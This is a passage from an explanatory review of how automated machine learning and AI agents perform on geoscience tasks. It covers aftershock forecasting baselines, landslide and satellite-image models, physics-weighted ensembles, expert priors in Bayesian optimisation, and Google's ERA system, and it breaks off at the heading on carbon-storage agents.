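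This model would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.09%, less than a hundredth of its current rate, for half of its alarms to be right. A test set with 1,000 "no landslide" points would be too small to confirm that rate, because the model would produce only about one false alarm. The researcher would need many more such points, which are easy to draw from a map but, like all pseudo-absences, may include unrecorded landslides.

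The formula can correct a balanced test result if the researcher knows how common landslides are and the test points are otherwise typical of the map. The Norwegian test points were not typical, because the team deliberately chose "no landslide" points that resembled landslides. The false-alarm rate the team measured therefore applies to difficult ground and would probably be lower across the whole landscape, which includes flat fields.

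Wąsala and colleagues also recommend running the finished model over a real area, including places without labels, and examining the results. They say this takes a lot of time and domain expertise and is hard, if not impossible, to automate.

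## What goes wrong when data must stand in for physical knowledge?

A machine-learning model can only use what is in its training data. Experts often know things about a system that the data don't include, such as how quickly an effect fades with distance or which measurement matters most. Without that knowledge, a model may need thousands of parameters to recover a simple rule, or it may learn a rule that fails outside the training data.

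### A deep network for aftershocks

Aftershocks are the smaller earthquakes that follow a large one, the mainshock. Seismologists have good empirical rules for how quickly aftershocks die away, but forecasting where they will happen is harder. DeVries, Viégas and colleagues tried to forecast their locations with a neural network in *Deep learning of aftershock patterns following large earthquakes* (*Nature*, 2018).

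The usual physical approach is to calculate the change in Coulomb failure stress:

$$\Delta \text{CFS} = \Delta\tau + \mu\,\Delta\sigma_n$$

Here $\Delta\tau$ is the change in the shear stress that pushes a nearby fault to slip, $\Delta\sigma_n$ is the change in the stress across the fault (positive if it unclamps the fault), and $\mu$ is a friction coefficient, 0.4 in this study. A positive result means the fault is closer to slipping. For a simple fault that slips sideways, the method predicts aftershocks in lobes beyond the two ends of the rupture and few right beside the rupture.

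DeVries and colleagues used 199 published models of how faults slipped in 118 mainshocks. They divided the rock around each rupture into 5-kilometre cubes and labelled each cube by whether it had an aftershock within a year. For each cube, they calculated six numbers that describe how the mainshock changed the stress there. The network's 12 inputs were the absolute values of these six numbers and the negatives of those values. The training data came from about three-quarters of the mainshocks and contained 4.7 million cubes, of which about 1.8% had an aftershock.

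The researchers designed the network by hand, without AutoML. It had six hidden layers of 50 neurons each and 13,451 adjustable parameters. On the remaining mainshocks it reached an AUC of 0.849, against 0.583 for Coulomb stress. Precision was low for both, at 6% for the network and 3% for Coulomb stress, so about 94 of every 100 cubes the network flagged had no aftershock.

### One neuron does as well

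Mignan and Broccardo (2019), in *One neuron is more informative than a deep neural network*, matched this result with logistic regression, which is equivalent to a single-neuron network. *Nature* published the final version as *One neuron versus deep learning in aftershock prediction*. The table combines their results with those of DeVries and colleagues.

| Forecast | Inputs | Fitted parameters | AUC |
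|---|---|---|---|
| Coulomb stress change | One stress measure | 0 | 0.583 |
| Largest change in shear stress | One stress measure | 0 | 0.847 |
| Deep network | 12 stress values | 13,451 | 0.849 |
| Logistic regression | Sum of the absolute stress changes | 2 | 0.85 |
| Logistic regression | Distance from the rupture and average slip | 3 | 0.86 |

The two-parameter model is less of a discovery than it seems. It is a logistic regression with one input, so its parameters only convert the stress measure into a probability. This leaves the ranking of places unchanged or exactly reverses it, and AUC depends only on the ranking. Mignan and Broccardo point out that several of the same researchers had already found in 2017 that such measures have AUCs of about 0.85.

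Before rounding, the network scored 0.8486 and the best simple stress measure 0.8474, a difference of only about 0.001. When DeVries and colleagues left out the cubes far below each rupture, the simple measures did slightly better, at 0.838 against 0.833. The team also ran 20 tests with only one slip model per mainshock, and the network did better in 18. It may have a small real advantage, but one far smaller than the gap between 0.583 and 0.849.

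The model based on distance and slip is more informative:

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(10.18\, -\, 2.32 \log_{10} r\, +\, 1.16 \log_{10} d)}}$$

$P$ is the predicted probability of an aftershock in a cube, $r$ is the cube's distance from the rupture and $d$ is the average slip, both in metres. The formula implies that the odds are roughly proportional to $\sqrt{d}/r$. Doubling the distance halves the odds, and quadrupling the slip doubles them. After one metre of slip, $P$ is 0.83 at 5 kilometres and 0.33 at 50 kilometres. These values can be used to rank places, but they are much too high as real probabilities because the training data was balanced between cubes with and without aftershocks.

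Seismologists already knew most of this. They generally accept that the density of aftershocks falls as a power of the distance from the rupture, and had studied this pattern since at least 1980 (Mignan, 2019, *Forecasting aftershocks*).

In *Neural Network Applications in Earthquake Prediction (1994-2019)*, Mignan and Broccardo (2019) explain why a network with 12 stress inputs learned nearly the same rule. Taking absolute values removes the signs of the stress changes, which determine the lobes in a Coulomb map. The remaining information is mostly distance from the rupture, scaled by the amount of slip. Consistent with this, the network's forecast for a simple fault showed a higher risk within about 10 kilometres in every direction.

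The Coulomb baseline may also have been unfairly weak. Mignan suggests, in what he calls speculation, that if the calculation assumed the mainshock released all the regional stress, Coulomb stress would also be higher all around the rupture and might score about 0.85.

### The dispute over the paper

More seriously, the data scientist Rajiv Shah argued in *Stand Up for Best Practices* (2019) that the study suffered from data leakage, citing the network's much higher AUC on the test data than on the training data. He also objected to the use of six layers, arguing that a simpler model would do. *Nature* declined to correct the study, saying that DeVries and colleagues were mainly interested in insight into the natural world, not in the details of algorithm design.

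DeVries and her co-author Brendan Meade rejected Shah's criticism, according to Synced's *Harvard & Google Seismic Paper Hit With Rebuttals* (2019). They wrote that they were earthquake scientists who had set out to learn about aftershock patterns and succeeded. Meade later replied to Mignan and Broccardo that the original paper had already shown a simpler model could closely approximate the network.

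A higher score on test data than on training data is unusual, but it does not prove leakage. The network's AUC ranged from 0.765 for the Chi-Chi earthquake in Taiwan to 0.956 for Kobe in Japan, so a test set of about 30 mainshocks could be easier by chance. DeVries and colleagues also kept all slip models of the same mainshock on one side of the split. In the 20 tests with one slip model per mainshock, the lowest AUC was 0.78, so the result depended somewhat on the data used. Even if there was leakage, it would not justify the extra layers, since one neuron did as well on the same data.

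Meade's reply is accurate, because the original paper did report the simple stress measures and their scores. However, its abstract gives only the AUC for Coulomb stress as a comparison, which makes the network's contribution look much larger than it was.

The team had domain experts, since DeVries and Meade were both earth scientists at Harvard, but their expertise did not go into the baseline. Although the paper compared the network's forecast for an idealised fault with 40 measures, including distance from the rupture, the AUCs it discusses are all for stress measures and networks.

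AutoML might have helped with part of this, because a search that included logistic regression would have shown how little the extra layers added. But it could not have found the model based on distance and slip, because neither was a column in the table, and adding them required someone who knew that they mattered.

### Other earthquake forecasts

Weak baselines are common in this field. Mignan and Broccardo reviewed 77 studies that used neural networks to predict earthquakes. Nearly all reported positive results, but only 47% compared the network with any baseline.

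In their review, Mignan and Broccardo also tested a simple rule on simulated earthquake records that had no warning signs before large earthquakes. They made predictions with the Gutenberg–Richter law, a formula from 1944 that relates the number of large earthquakes to the number of small ones. The score was recall minus the false-alarm rate, so 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The rule scored up to 0.67, so a network with a similar score has not necessarily found a warning sign. Some of the published scores also come from very few cases, including a perfect score based on two large earthquakes.

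Igilik (2026), in *Evaluating Neural Probabilistic Forecasts of Sparse Earthquake Counts*, found a similar problem when correcting an earlier version of the same study. The study's models forecast weekly earthquake counts on a grid over the Tian Shan and Pamir mountains in Central Asia. The neural network had seemed better than a linear model, but the linear model did not account for some cells having more earthquakes than others. Adding a separate baseline for each cell reduced the network's advantage to 3.4%, which was not statistically significant and came entirely from one week in one cell, out of 4,420 cell-weeks scored.

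A different simple change did have a large effect. Earthquakes trigger other earthquakes, so their counts vary more than they would under a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts. A standard aftershock model with Poisson counts predicted 0.72 cell-weeks with three or more earthquakes in the test period, but there were six. After Igilik added one parameter for the extra variation, the same model predicted 4.45.

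### When the table cannot hold the useful information

In the aftershock case, the useful variables existed but nobody had put them in the table. When Arp and colleagues tried to fill cloud gaps in satellite images with Auto-sklearn, the useful information was in the clear pixels around each gap, and that information did not fit into a table with fixed columns.

In the table Wąsala and colleagues describe, each row represented one pixel, with inputs from the cloudy image and a clear image of the same place on another date. A pixel at the edge of a cloud may have five clear neighbours, while one in the middle has none, so the models had to work without neighbouring pixels.

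The relationship between the two dates was inconsistent, which helps explain why the models predicted roughly the mean of their inputs. Suppose, for example, that a set of fields all had a brightness of 0.3 on the earlier date. Half have since been harvested and now have a brightness of 0.5, while the others have grown denser and have a brightness of 0.1. A model given only the earlier value minimises its average squared error by predicting 0.3 for every field, which is wrong for all of them. Such predictions produce an unrealistic image when repeated across the whole area covered by a cloud.

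A person would look at the visible part of the field to see whether the farmer had harvested it. Nearby pixels tend to be alike, which makes random test splits too easy but is very useful for filling gaps. A longer Auto-sklearn search would not have helped much, because none of its candidate models could use neighbouring pixels. Arp and colleagues found that their own method, which does use them, complemented the Auto-sklearn model, so the information from the other date was still useful.

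### When extra data crowds out the main signal

Adding more data can cause a different problem. Wąsala and others developed AutoMergeNet, a neural architecture search system for combining several kinds of data. It gives each kind its own branch of the network, then searches for the type of branch, the depth at which the branches join and how to combine them.

The team used it to detect methane plumes in satellite data. An expert knows that the methane image is the main evidence and that the other layers only help to interpret it. The network had trouble learning this order of importance. It sometimes reported a plume in a visibly empty image because the other layers influenced its prediction too much.

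This can happen when the supporting layers are correlated with the label in the training data. For example, if most of the labelled plumes came from desert oil fields, a layer that describes the ground would help the network predict "plume" wherever there is desert. Those predictions would score well on a validation set from the same places.

The team repaired the system by adding a classifier that sees only the methane image, so that the main evidence always directly affects the result. Wąsala and colleagues give no scores for the repair in their survey, so it is unclear how many false plumes it removed. They do say the search space already suited the problem. The labels alone did not teach the network which data to rely on, so people had to build that into its structure.

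### Why an important feature may not be a cause

Many AutoML tools report feature importance, which measures how much each feature contributes to a model's predictions. One common method shuffles the values in one column and measures how much the model's score drops. The resulting list only describes how one model uses one dataset. It does not explain the process scientists are studying, though they may want to read it that way.

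A model trained on Norway's crowd-sourced landslide database, for example, would probably rank distance to a road as very important, because most recorded landslides are close to one. Roads can cause landslides by cutting into slopes, but people are also more likely to report a landslide they can see from a road. The importance score would be the same whichever explanation is right. The satellite survey found a much smaller share of landslides near roads, which suggests that reporting explains much of the pattern in the database.

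Importance scores can also be too low. If a table contains both slope and a ruggedness index that nearly duplicates it, shuffling either one may barely affect the model's score, because the other still supplies the same information. Both then look unimportant, even if steepness is the main cause of the landslides.

In the aftershock study, DeVries and colleagues found that each of three simple stress measures explained more than 98% of the variation in the network's forecast for an idealised fault, and suggested that these measures may control how earthquakes are triggered. But distance and slip predict aftershocks just as well, so we cannot tell from these scores which stress measure matters physically, if any does.

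Wąsala and colleagues recommend treating importance scores as a starting point for investigation and checking them against physical understanding. They cite research showing that people tend to read too much into numerical explanations. Early-career geoscientists Zaccagnino, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) add in their open letter, *The Human Guarantee*, that generative AI can quickly turn correlations into a plausible story with no tested physical basis.

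### Features that hide the measurements

Interpretation gets harder when the software also creates the features. Satellites measure reflected light in several bands, which are ranges of wavelength. Plants reflect a lot of near-infrared light and little red light. A common vegetation index uses this fact:

$$\text{NDVI} = \frac{N - R}{N + R}$$

$N$ is the near-infrared reflectance and $R$ is the red reflectance. In an invented example, a healthy crop with $N = 0.50$ and $R = 0.05$ has an index of 0.82, while a dry crop with $N = 0.30$ and $R = 0.20$ has an index of 0.20. If a yield model relies on this index, an agronomist can see which two measurements the index uses and judge whether the relationship makes sense.

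Principal component analysis instead creates weighted sums of all the bands, with weights chosen to capture as much of the variation in the data as possible. For Sentinel-2, one component can mix 13 bands. Many different combinations of reflectances give the same value, so an agronomist cannot tell from a change in a component what has changed on the ground. Such features can still predict better than vegetation indices, as the tomato study found.

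Automation does not always require this trade-off. Wąsala and colleagues describe a study by Naik and colleagues in which the software chose which bands to use and how to combine them. The result is a formula, like a vegetation index, that people can trace back to the bands.

### Features that matter only for a few cases

AutoML tools such as AutoGluon, PyCaret and TPOT can also drop features automatically. Wąsala and colleagues warn that this may remove a feature that matters greatly for a small group of cases but hardly affects overall accuracy.

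In an invented example, 20 of 1,000 test slopes are on marine clay, and one feature records whether a slope is on this clay.

| | Correct with the clay feature | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|
| 20 clay slopes | 18 (90%) | 8 (40%) |
| 980 other slopes | 882 (90%) | 882 (90%) |
| All 1,000 slopes | 900 (90%) | 890 (89%) |

Overall accuracy falls by one percentage point, which is about one standard error for a test set of 1,000 slopes. The software could easily drop the feature as useless. The model would then be wrong about most of the clay slopes, which can fail suddenly.

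Some researchers run AutoML on several sets of features and choose between the results themselves. This makes the choice easier to see but does not solve the problem, because they still compare the results by overall score. According to the survey, users of current AutoML frameworks cannot specify subgroups for the software to protect. They can check a subgroup's accuracy afterwards, but only if someone knows which group to check. With only 20 cases, that check would be imprecise.

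### Mapping where a model applies

Many of these failures get worse when models extrapolate. H2O's soil water models, for example, broke conservation laws and became unreliable outside the range of their training data. In 2021, Meyer and Pebesma proposed a partial remedy called the area of applicability, which is the part of a map where conditions are similar enough to the training data for the model's cross-validation score to be a reasonable guide to its accuracy.

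The method calculates a dissimilarity index for each place on the map:

1. Rescale every feature by its mean and standard deviation in the training data, then multiply it by its importance in the model.
2. Find the distance, measured in these rescaled features, from the new place to the most similar training point.
3. Divide by the average distance between pairs of training points.

An index of 0 means that the place has the same feature values as some training point. To set a cut-off, the method also calculates the index for each training point, comparing that point only with points in other cross-validation folds. The cut-off is normally $Q_3 + 1.5(Q_3 - Q_1)$, where $Q_1$ and $Q_3$ are the lower and upper quartiles of the training points' index values. Places with an index above the cut-off are outside the area of applicability.

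Suppose a landslide model uses slope, with a standard deviation of 10 degrees and an importance weight of 2, and rainfall, with a standard deviation of 25 millimetres and a weight of 1. The average distance between training points is 2.5. The lower and upper quartiles of the training points' index values are 0.10 and 0.26, so the cut-off is 0.50.

| | Place A | Place B |
|---|---|---|
| Slope difference from the most similar training point | 3 degrees | 6 degrees |
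| Rainfall difference from the same point | 20 mm | 40 mm |
| Distance | $\sqrt{0.6^2 + 0.8^2} = 1.0$ | $\sqrt{1.2^2 + 1.6^2} = 2.0$ |
| Dissimilarity index | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Inside the area of applicability? | Yes | No |

The map could show place B in grey instead of giving it a danger class. This is useful because most models give a prediction for every cell, however unfamiliar its conditions.

The index covers only the features in the table. If place A has a thick layer of loose soil and the training slopes do not, the index is still 0.4 unless soil thickness is one of the features. The index also cannot detect wrong labels or a rule that changes from one region to another.

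The importance weights are another weak point. If all the training data come from one climate, temperature barely varies, so the model hardly uses it and its weight is close to zero. The index may then change little when a new region is much colder, although it should detect such differences.

The area of applicability also depends on how the folds are chosen. When the training points are clustered, random folds put similar points in different folds, which gives a low cut-off and a small area. Holding out whole regions usually gives a larger area, but also a higher estimated error within it. The index depends only on the most similar training point, so one unusual landslide can bring a whole type of terrain into the area of applicability.

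## How can expert knowledge be built into an automated search?

Experts can add knowledge in five places: the models that the search combines, the limits of the search space, the order in which the software tries candidates, the score it optimises, and the decisions made while the search is running. In the first four, the expert makes a judgement once and the software applies it to every case or candidate. These places differ mainly in what happens when the judgement is wrong.

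| Where knowledge enters | What the expert does once | What the software then repeats | Can the data correct a mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical models | Builds the models and lists the conditions that affect them | Decides how far to trust each model in each case | Partly, by giving a bad model little weight |
| Search space | Rules out unsuitable designs | Searches what is left | No |
| Search order | Describes which settings are probably good | Tries those first | Yes, given enough time |
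| Objective | Sets the cost of each kind of error | Scores every candidate by that cost | No |
| During the search | Nothing, but can step in at any time | Everything in between | Sometimes |

### Weighting physical models case by case

Geoscientists often have several competing models of the same quantity, each of which works better in some conditions than in others. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamically weighted ensemble of geoscientific models via automated machine-learning-based classification*, used AutoML to decide how much to trust each model instead of predicting the quantity directly:

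1. For each measurement in the training data, find the existing model that came closest and use its name as the label.
2. Have H2O AutoML train a classifier that predicts this label from the conditions, such as soil type or air temperature.
3. For a new case, use the classifier's probabilities as weights.

The estimate is then

$$\hat{y} = \sum_{n=1}^{N} w_n(x)\, p_n, \qquad \sum_{n=1}^{N} w_n(x) = 1$$

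where $p_n$ is the prediction of model $n$ and $w_n(x)$ is its weight under conditions $x$. Suppose three models predict 80, 100 and 150. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the estimate is 100. In drier conditions the weights might be 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, and the same predictions would give 133. A simple average gives 110 in both cases.

The estimate always lies between the lowest and highest predictions, which rules out values more extreme than any of the models would give. But if all the predictions are too low, the estimate will be too low as well.

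The team tested this on two quantities. The first was how much water a soil holds at a given suction, with 118,599 measurements from 49,855 soil samples. The second was evapotranspiration (water that evaporates from the ground and from plants), with 83,621 records from 47 cropland stations.

| Quantity | Models combined | R²: simple average | R²: AutoML weights | Error (RMSE): simple average | Error (RMSE): AutoML weights |
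|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soil water | 13 | 0.797 | 0.872 | 0.055 m³/m³ | 0.043 m³/m³ |
| Evapotranspiration | 6 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 24.4 W/m² | 16.4 W/m² |

AutoML weights also did better than methods that give each model the same weight everywhere. However, the figures in the table cover all the data, including the 75% used for training. The method did better on the test data too, but the split was random, so measurements from the same station or soil sample could be in both the training and test sets.

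The classifier was surprisingly bad at identifying the best soil model. Its average error per class was at least 77%, compared with about 92% for random guessing among 13 models. The weights still helped, probably because many of the soil models are similar and some were built from the same data, so favouring the second-best one does little harm.

A referee of the preprint *Dynamic weighted ensemble of geoscientific models via automated machine learning-based classification* asked whether a single model such as XGBoost, a type of gradient-boosted trees, could find the weights just as well. Hao Chen replied that AutoML sometimes only slightly outperforms single models, but saves the user from guessing which one will work. The evapotranspiration results partly support both views. One XGBoost model had the lowest error of all 32 classifiers, with an R² of 0.87, but the other 11 XGBoost models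 reached only 0.76 to 0.83.

H2O had ranked that best XGBoost model eleventh, because it ranked classifiers by how well they named the best physical model and not by the error of the final estimate. (The lower error may partly reflect overfitting, since it includes the training data.)

### Did AutoML alone break the laws of physics?

AutoML that predicted evapotranspiration directly scored slightly higher than the weighted physical models. Chen and colleagues call this advantage an illusion, because they think the direct model does not conserve energy. The energy a field receives has to go somewhere:

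$$LE = R_n - H - G$$

$LE$ is the energy used for evapotranspiration, $R_n$ is net radiation, $H$ is the heat that goes into the air and $G$ is the heat that goes into the ground. Researchers can measure $LE$ directly or calculate it from the other three. The team trained one AutoML model on the measured values and another on the calculated values, and the two models' scores differed considerably. The weighted physical models scored about the same against both sets of values.

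This is indirect evidence. The two versions of the measurements also differ, with an R² of only 0.76 between them, so models trained on them should differ too. A more direct test would be to predict all the energy flows and check whether they add up.

Wąsala and colleagues cite the study as a case where AutoML violated conservation laws and became unreliable outside its training data. The study supports a weaker claim, because it compared direct AutoML with the physical models only for evapotranspiration, not for soil water, and did not test either approach in held-out regions.

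The soil models are mostly empirical formulas, and some are lookup tables or neural networks, so they contain less physics than the term "physical model" suggests. About 88% of the soil samples came from the contiguous United States. North of 50 degrees, where samples are scarce, the new global map differs considerably from an earlier one with fixed weights, and no independent data shows which is more accurate.

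### Limiting what the search may try

An expert can restrict the search space to designs that suit the data. For example, a hyperspectral image records hundreds of narrow wavelength bands, which can matter as much as the shapes in the image. Wąsala and colleagues describe an architecture search by Zhang and colleagues whose building blocks process the bands and the spatial pattern separately. Other teams added dilated convolutions, which cover more of the surroundings by sampling pixels some distance apart. Zhang and Ma found that this wider view helps distinguish garbage dumps from similar-looking sites.

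However, the limits may exclude the best model. How much this matters depends partly on the amount of validation data. Suppose the limits leave only candidates with a true accuracy of 0.80 and exclude one with 0.83. A wide search includes the better candidate along with 1,000 others at 0.80. With 400 validation points and independent errors, the highest score among the 1,000 would be about 0.865 by chance, so the search would choose the better candidate only about 4% of the time. The limits would then barely reduce the chosen model's expected accuracy. With 10,000 validation points, the highest score among the 1,000 would be about 0.813 and the search would almost always choose the better candidate, so the limits would lower the chosen model's accuracy by three percentage points.

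Narrow limits on the search make the most sense when labels are scarce, as they often are for satellite images. Wąsala and colleagues note that such searches tend to improve predictions but produce few new designs. Changing the search space of a ready-made tool can also take a lot of programming, so a geologist may need a machine-learning expert to do it.

When an expert limits the search to a numerical range, a best candidate at the edge of that range suggests that it is too narrow. The results will not show, however, whether the expert was wrong to exclude a whole type of model.

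### Telling the search where to look first

A softer option is to keep the whole search space and tell the software which settings are probably good. Hvarfner, Stoll and colleagues (2022), in *πBO*, do this by changing the acquisition function, which Bayesian optimisation uses to pick the next candidate. The expert gives a prior $\pi(x)$, a probability distribution over where the best setting is likely to be. At try number $n$, the software picks

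$$x_n \in \underset{x}{\operatorname{argmax}}\ \alpha(x)\, \pi(x)^{\beta/n}$$

where $\alpha(x)$ is the ordinary acquisition value, such as expected improvement, and $\beta$ is how confident the expert is. As $n$ grows, the exponent approaches zero and the prior's factor approaches 1 everywhere, so the search gradually returns to normal.

The following invented example shows how a wrong prior fades. An expert gives shallow trees a prior value 100 times that of deep trees, but the expected improvement from deep trees is actually ten times larger. The search will make 100 tries, and $\beta$ is 10, following the team's rule of using a tenth of the number of tries. The prior then favours shallow trees by a factor of $100^{10/n}$:

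| Try | Prior's factor in favour of shallow trees | What the software prefers |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10,000 | Shallow trees |
| 10 | 100 | Shallow trees |
| 20 | 10 | Tie |
| 40 | 3.2 | Deep trees |
| 100 | 1.6 | Deep trees |

The mistake wastes about 20 tries. With $\beta = 50$, the tie would come only at try 100, when the search is over. The example keeps the expected improvements fixed to simplify the arithmetic. In a real search, they change after every try and tend to fall near settings already tested, so the software may move on sooner.

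Good priors can save a lot of time. On a small image classification task, πBO did better after 4 tries than ordinary Bayesian optimisation after 50, a 12.5-fold speed-up. On a task of outlining nerve cells in microscope images, the speed-up was 2.5-fold. In both cases, the team centred the prior on published default settings, which people had found through earlier tuning. All scores are from validation data, because the team had no test data for these tasks.

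Two newer methods try to detect bad priors instead of just waiting for their influence to fade. *Dynamic Priors in Bayesian Optimization for Hyperparameter Optimization* (Fehring, Wever et al., 2025) lets the expert add priors during the search. Before accepting a prior, the software uses its surrogate to compare settings drawn from the prior with settings near the best one so far, and rejects the prior if it looks much less promising. When the surrogate was a random forest, the search needed this check to recover from deliberately bad priors. However, the check often missed bad priors on one task and was too cautious about good ones on two others.

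In *DisCoMBO*, Seng, Wittelsbach and Kersting (2026) instead check whether a suggestion is typical of the settings that have scored well so far. Their check was better at telling helpful priors from misleading ones on the two tasks where they compared the checks. With helpful priors, their method matched or beat its competitors on seven of nine tasks.

Both teams simulated their experts, building priors from settings they already knew to be good or bad. The results show how much a search gains from good advice, but not how often real experts give it. The advice is also usually about hyperparameters, which a machine-learning expert knows more about than a geologist. A domain expert has more to offer when the settings describe something physical, as in the wind-farm layout task in *DisCoMBO*.

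A more serious limitation for science is that these methods evaluate the expert's prior by the validation score. In the earlier example with three landslide models, logistic regression ranked last with random folds but first when whole regions were held out. An expert who favoured it for use in a new district would be right. With random folds, however, the search would gradually give her prior less weight, and a check for bad priors might reject it immediately, so she would do better to change the folds to hold out whole regions.

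### Putting the cost of errors into the score

Experts can also change what the search optimises. Ordinary accuracy counts every mistake equally, but some confusions between rock types matter much more than others. The organisers of FORCE 2020, a contest to identify rock types from well logs off Norway, therefore scored entries with a penalty matrix based on geologists' judgement. The matrix $A$ has a penalty for each pair of true and predicted rock types, with zero for a correct answer. The average penalty over $N$ samples is

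$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} A(y_i, \hat{y}_i)$$

where $y_i$ is the true rock type and $\hat{y}_i$ is the predicted one. Suppose, with invented penalties, that confusing sandstone with shaly sandstone costs 1 and confusing sandstone with salt costs 4. Two models each classify 100 samples:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Sandstone confused with shaly sandstone | 12 | 2 |
| Sandstone confused with salt | 0 | 6 |
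| Accuracy | 88% | 92% |
| Average penalty | 0.12 | 0.26 |

A search for the highest accuracy would choose model B, while a search for the lowest penalty would choose model A. Once geologists have written the matrix, nobody has to review every candidate's errors. But the right penalties depend on the purpose, and an engineer planning a tunnel through the same rocks might need different ones. The matrix affects only the choice between candidates, unless the software also uses it in training.

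The same approach could help prevent poor performance on small groups of cases. In their survey, Wąsala and colleagues propose multi-objective search, in which the software optimises both overall accuracy and equal performance across subgroups. The subgroups could be defined using information already stored with satellite data, such as location and date. Researchers already use multi-objective search to find networks that are both accurate and small enough to run on a satellite, but the survey gives no results for its use with subgroups.

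A multi-objective search usually returns several candidates for a person to choose from. Suppose three landslide models have these accuracies:

| | All slopes | Slopes on marine clay |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.91 | 0.40 |
| Model 2 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Model 3 | 0.88 | 0.80 |

The software can discard model 3, because model 2 is better on both counts. Choosing between the other two is a matter of judgement, but most people would probably give up one percentage point overall to avoid being wrong about most of the clay slopes.

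A search for equal performance across subgroups could choose a model that is right only 60% of the time in every subgroup, so it may be better to maximise the accuracy of the worst subgroup. The score for a subgroup as small as the 20 clay slopes in the earlier example is also noisy, so a search through hundreds of candidates would tend to pick one that scored well by chance.

### Keeping people involved during the search

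Lindauer, Karl and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that AutoML research has paid too little attention to what its different users need and expect. They call for human-centred AutoML, which they think would produce more useful tools and make it easier to take account of concerns such as interpretability. The review by Azevedo and colleagues gives some support to this complaint, listing 25 limitations of AutoML tools, including poor transparency and limited flexibility in complex cases, and 18 benefits.

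Experts seem reluctant to hand over control. Hvarfner and colleagues cite a survey of papers from two major machine-learning conferences in 2019 and 2020, in which manual search was the most common tuning method and Bayesian optimisation accounted for less than 7%. Fehring and colleagues cite more recent work by Kannengießer and colleagues on why practitioners choose particular tuning methods, and identify a perceived lack of control as one problem.

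Researchers have tried several ways of giving people more control over the search. Fehring and colleagues report that Xu and colleagues let users veto a candidate before the software evaluates it, and that Adachi and colleagues let users choose between proposed candidates. Niwa and colleagues built an interface in which a language model proposes designs and people guide it in ordinary language. Their user studies suggest that this helps to avoid getting stuck on a mediocre design while leaving users in control. These results are encouraging, but they do not show that a geologist would end up with a better landslide map.

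The main objection is that experts add their own biases. Hvarfner and colleagues warn that a high $\beta$ could reinforce users' beliefs, because the software would find improvements only in the area they already favoured. Fehring and colleagues also warn that priors can encode bias or amplify misconceptions. This is a concern in geoscience, where experts often disagree about what a map or seismic image shows.

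The objection is weaker for priors, since a wrong prior mostly wastes time as long as $\beta$ is modest and the validation is sound. Search limits and penalties need more scrutiny, because the search cannot correct them. One way to check a search limit is to run the search again without it and compare the two winning models on data that neither search has used. A penalty matrix cannot be checked this way, because the winner depends on which errors people consider worse. It makes more sense to ask several geologists for their penalties separately and see whether the same model wins each time.

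## Can AI agents supply the knowledge that a domain expert would?

AI agents can supply part of this knowledge. They can draw on published research, write code for methods that no AutoML tool includes, and build models that score higher than many designed by people. But in the studies below, people still chose the data, the scoring metric and usually the final test. Some of the agents' reported gains also came from comparisons with weak baselines.

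A classic AutoML system can only return something from its search space. An agent writes a program, runs it, reads the score and any error messages, and then writes another, so it can try steps that its developers never listed. Auto-sklearn could not fill cloud gaps well because its table did not include neighbouring pixels, but an agent could have written code to collect them. In the aftershock study, an agent could have calculated each cube's distance from the rupture. It might well have done so, since seismologists have published for decades on how aftershocks vary with that distance.

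When a trial crashes, an agent can also read the error message and fix the cause, whereas many AutoML searches discard the trial.

### Google's ERA

Empirical Research Assistance (ERA) is a Google system that writes scientific programs and tries to raise their score on a given task. Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues (2025), in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, describe the procedure:

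1. A person gives a language model the task, the data and the metric, sometimes with a summary of a research paper to follow.
2. The model writes a program, and ERA runs and scores it.
3. ERA picks one of the programs written so far and asks the model to improve it.
4. ERA scores the new program, adds it to the tree as a branch of the old one, and returns to step 3.

In step 3, ERA picks the program $u$ with the highest value of

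$$R(u) + \frac{c}{|T|} \cdot \frac{\sqrt{N}}{1 + V(u)}$$

Better-ranked programs have a higher $R(u)$, and $|T|$ is the number of programs so far. $V(u)$ counts the program and all its descendants, $N$ is the sum of $V$ over all programs, and the constant $c$ is set to 1. The second term favours programs that ERA has rarely built on.

Suppose there are 100 programs and $N$ is 400. The best program has a rank score of 1 and 18 descendants, so its value is 1.01. Another program has a rank score of 0.95 and no descendants, so its value is 1.05, and ERA builds on it next. The search can therefore return to an old idea when a line of changes stops helping. Scores usually level off after 300 to 1,000 programs.

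In its test on geographic data, ERA had to assign each pixel in a set of overhead images to one of 17 land cover classes. The score is the average overlap between predicted and true areas.

| Model | Source | Average overlap |
|---|---|---|
| SegFormer | ERA | 0.82 |
| U-Net++ | ERA | 0.81 |
| U-Net | ERA | 0.80 |
| RE-Net | Published 2021 | 0.762 |
| FURSformer | Published 2023 | 0.753 |
| SCGLU-Net | Published 2024 | 0.666 |
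| MA-UNet | Published 2022 | 0.619 |
| W13 Net | Published 2025 | 0.580 |

ERA's three programs all use previously published network designs and average the predictions for several flipped or rotated copies of each image. A good machine-learning expert might have made the same choices, which require no special knowledge of land cover. People had already chosen the 17 classes and labelled the pixels.

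The comparison is also imprecise. The competing scores come from earlier papers, which may have split the images differently. Aygün and colleagues describe only a training set and a test set of 420 images for this task, and do not make clear which images the search used for guidance. If it used the test images, selection bias will have raised ERA's scores somewhat.

ERA faced stronger competition in forecasting COVID-19 hospital admissions. Dozens of expert teams send weekly forecasts for US states and territories to a hub run by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which combines them into an ensemble. The hub scores forecasts on accuracy and on how well they express uncertainty, and lower scores are better. Over the 2024–25 season, ERA averaged 26 and the ensemble 29. ERA chose each model using six weeks of data and then forecast later weeks, which is an appropriate split.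 However, it used the admissions data as they stood in May 2025, while the teams had only the data available each week.

In three weeks of April 2025, however, the same ERA approach did worse than the ensemble, scoring 14.39 against 12.85 (lower is better). A different ERA program did better than both, at 11.63. This program combined a model of how fast the infection spreads with one based on seasonal averages from past years. Two expert teams had developed these models, and ERA worked from short descriptions of them.

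Aygün and colleagues tried several dozen strategies on those three weeks, and 14 beat the ensemble, so luck probably contributed to the best score. But the winning hybrid had already ranked second on earlier validation data, so luck is less likely to explain its whole lead. ERA seems good at combining ideas that experts have already written down.

### Four agents for carbon storage

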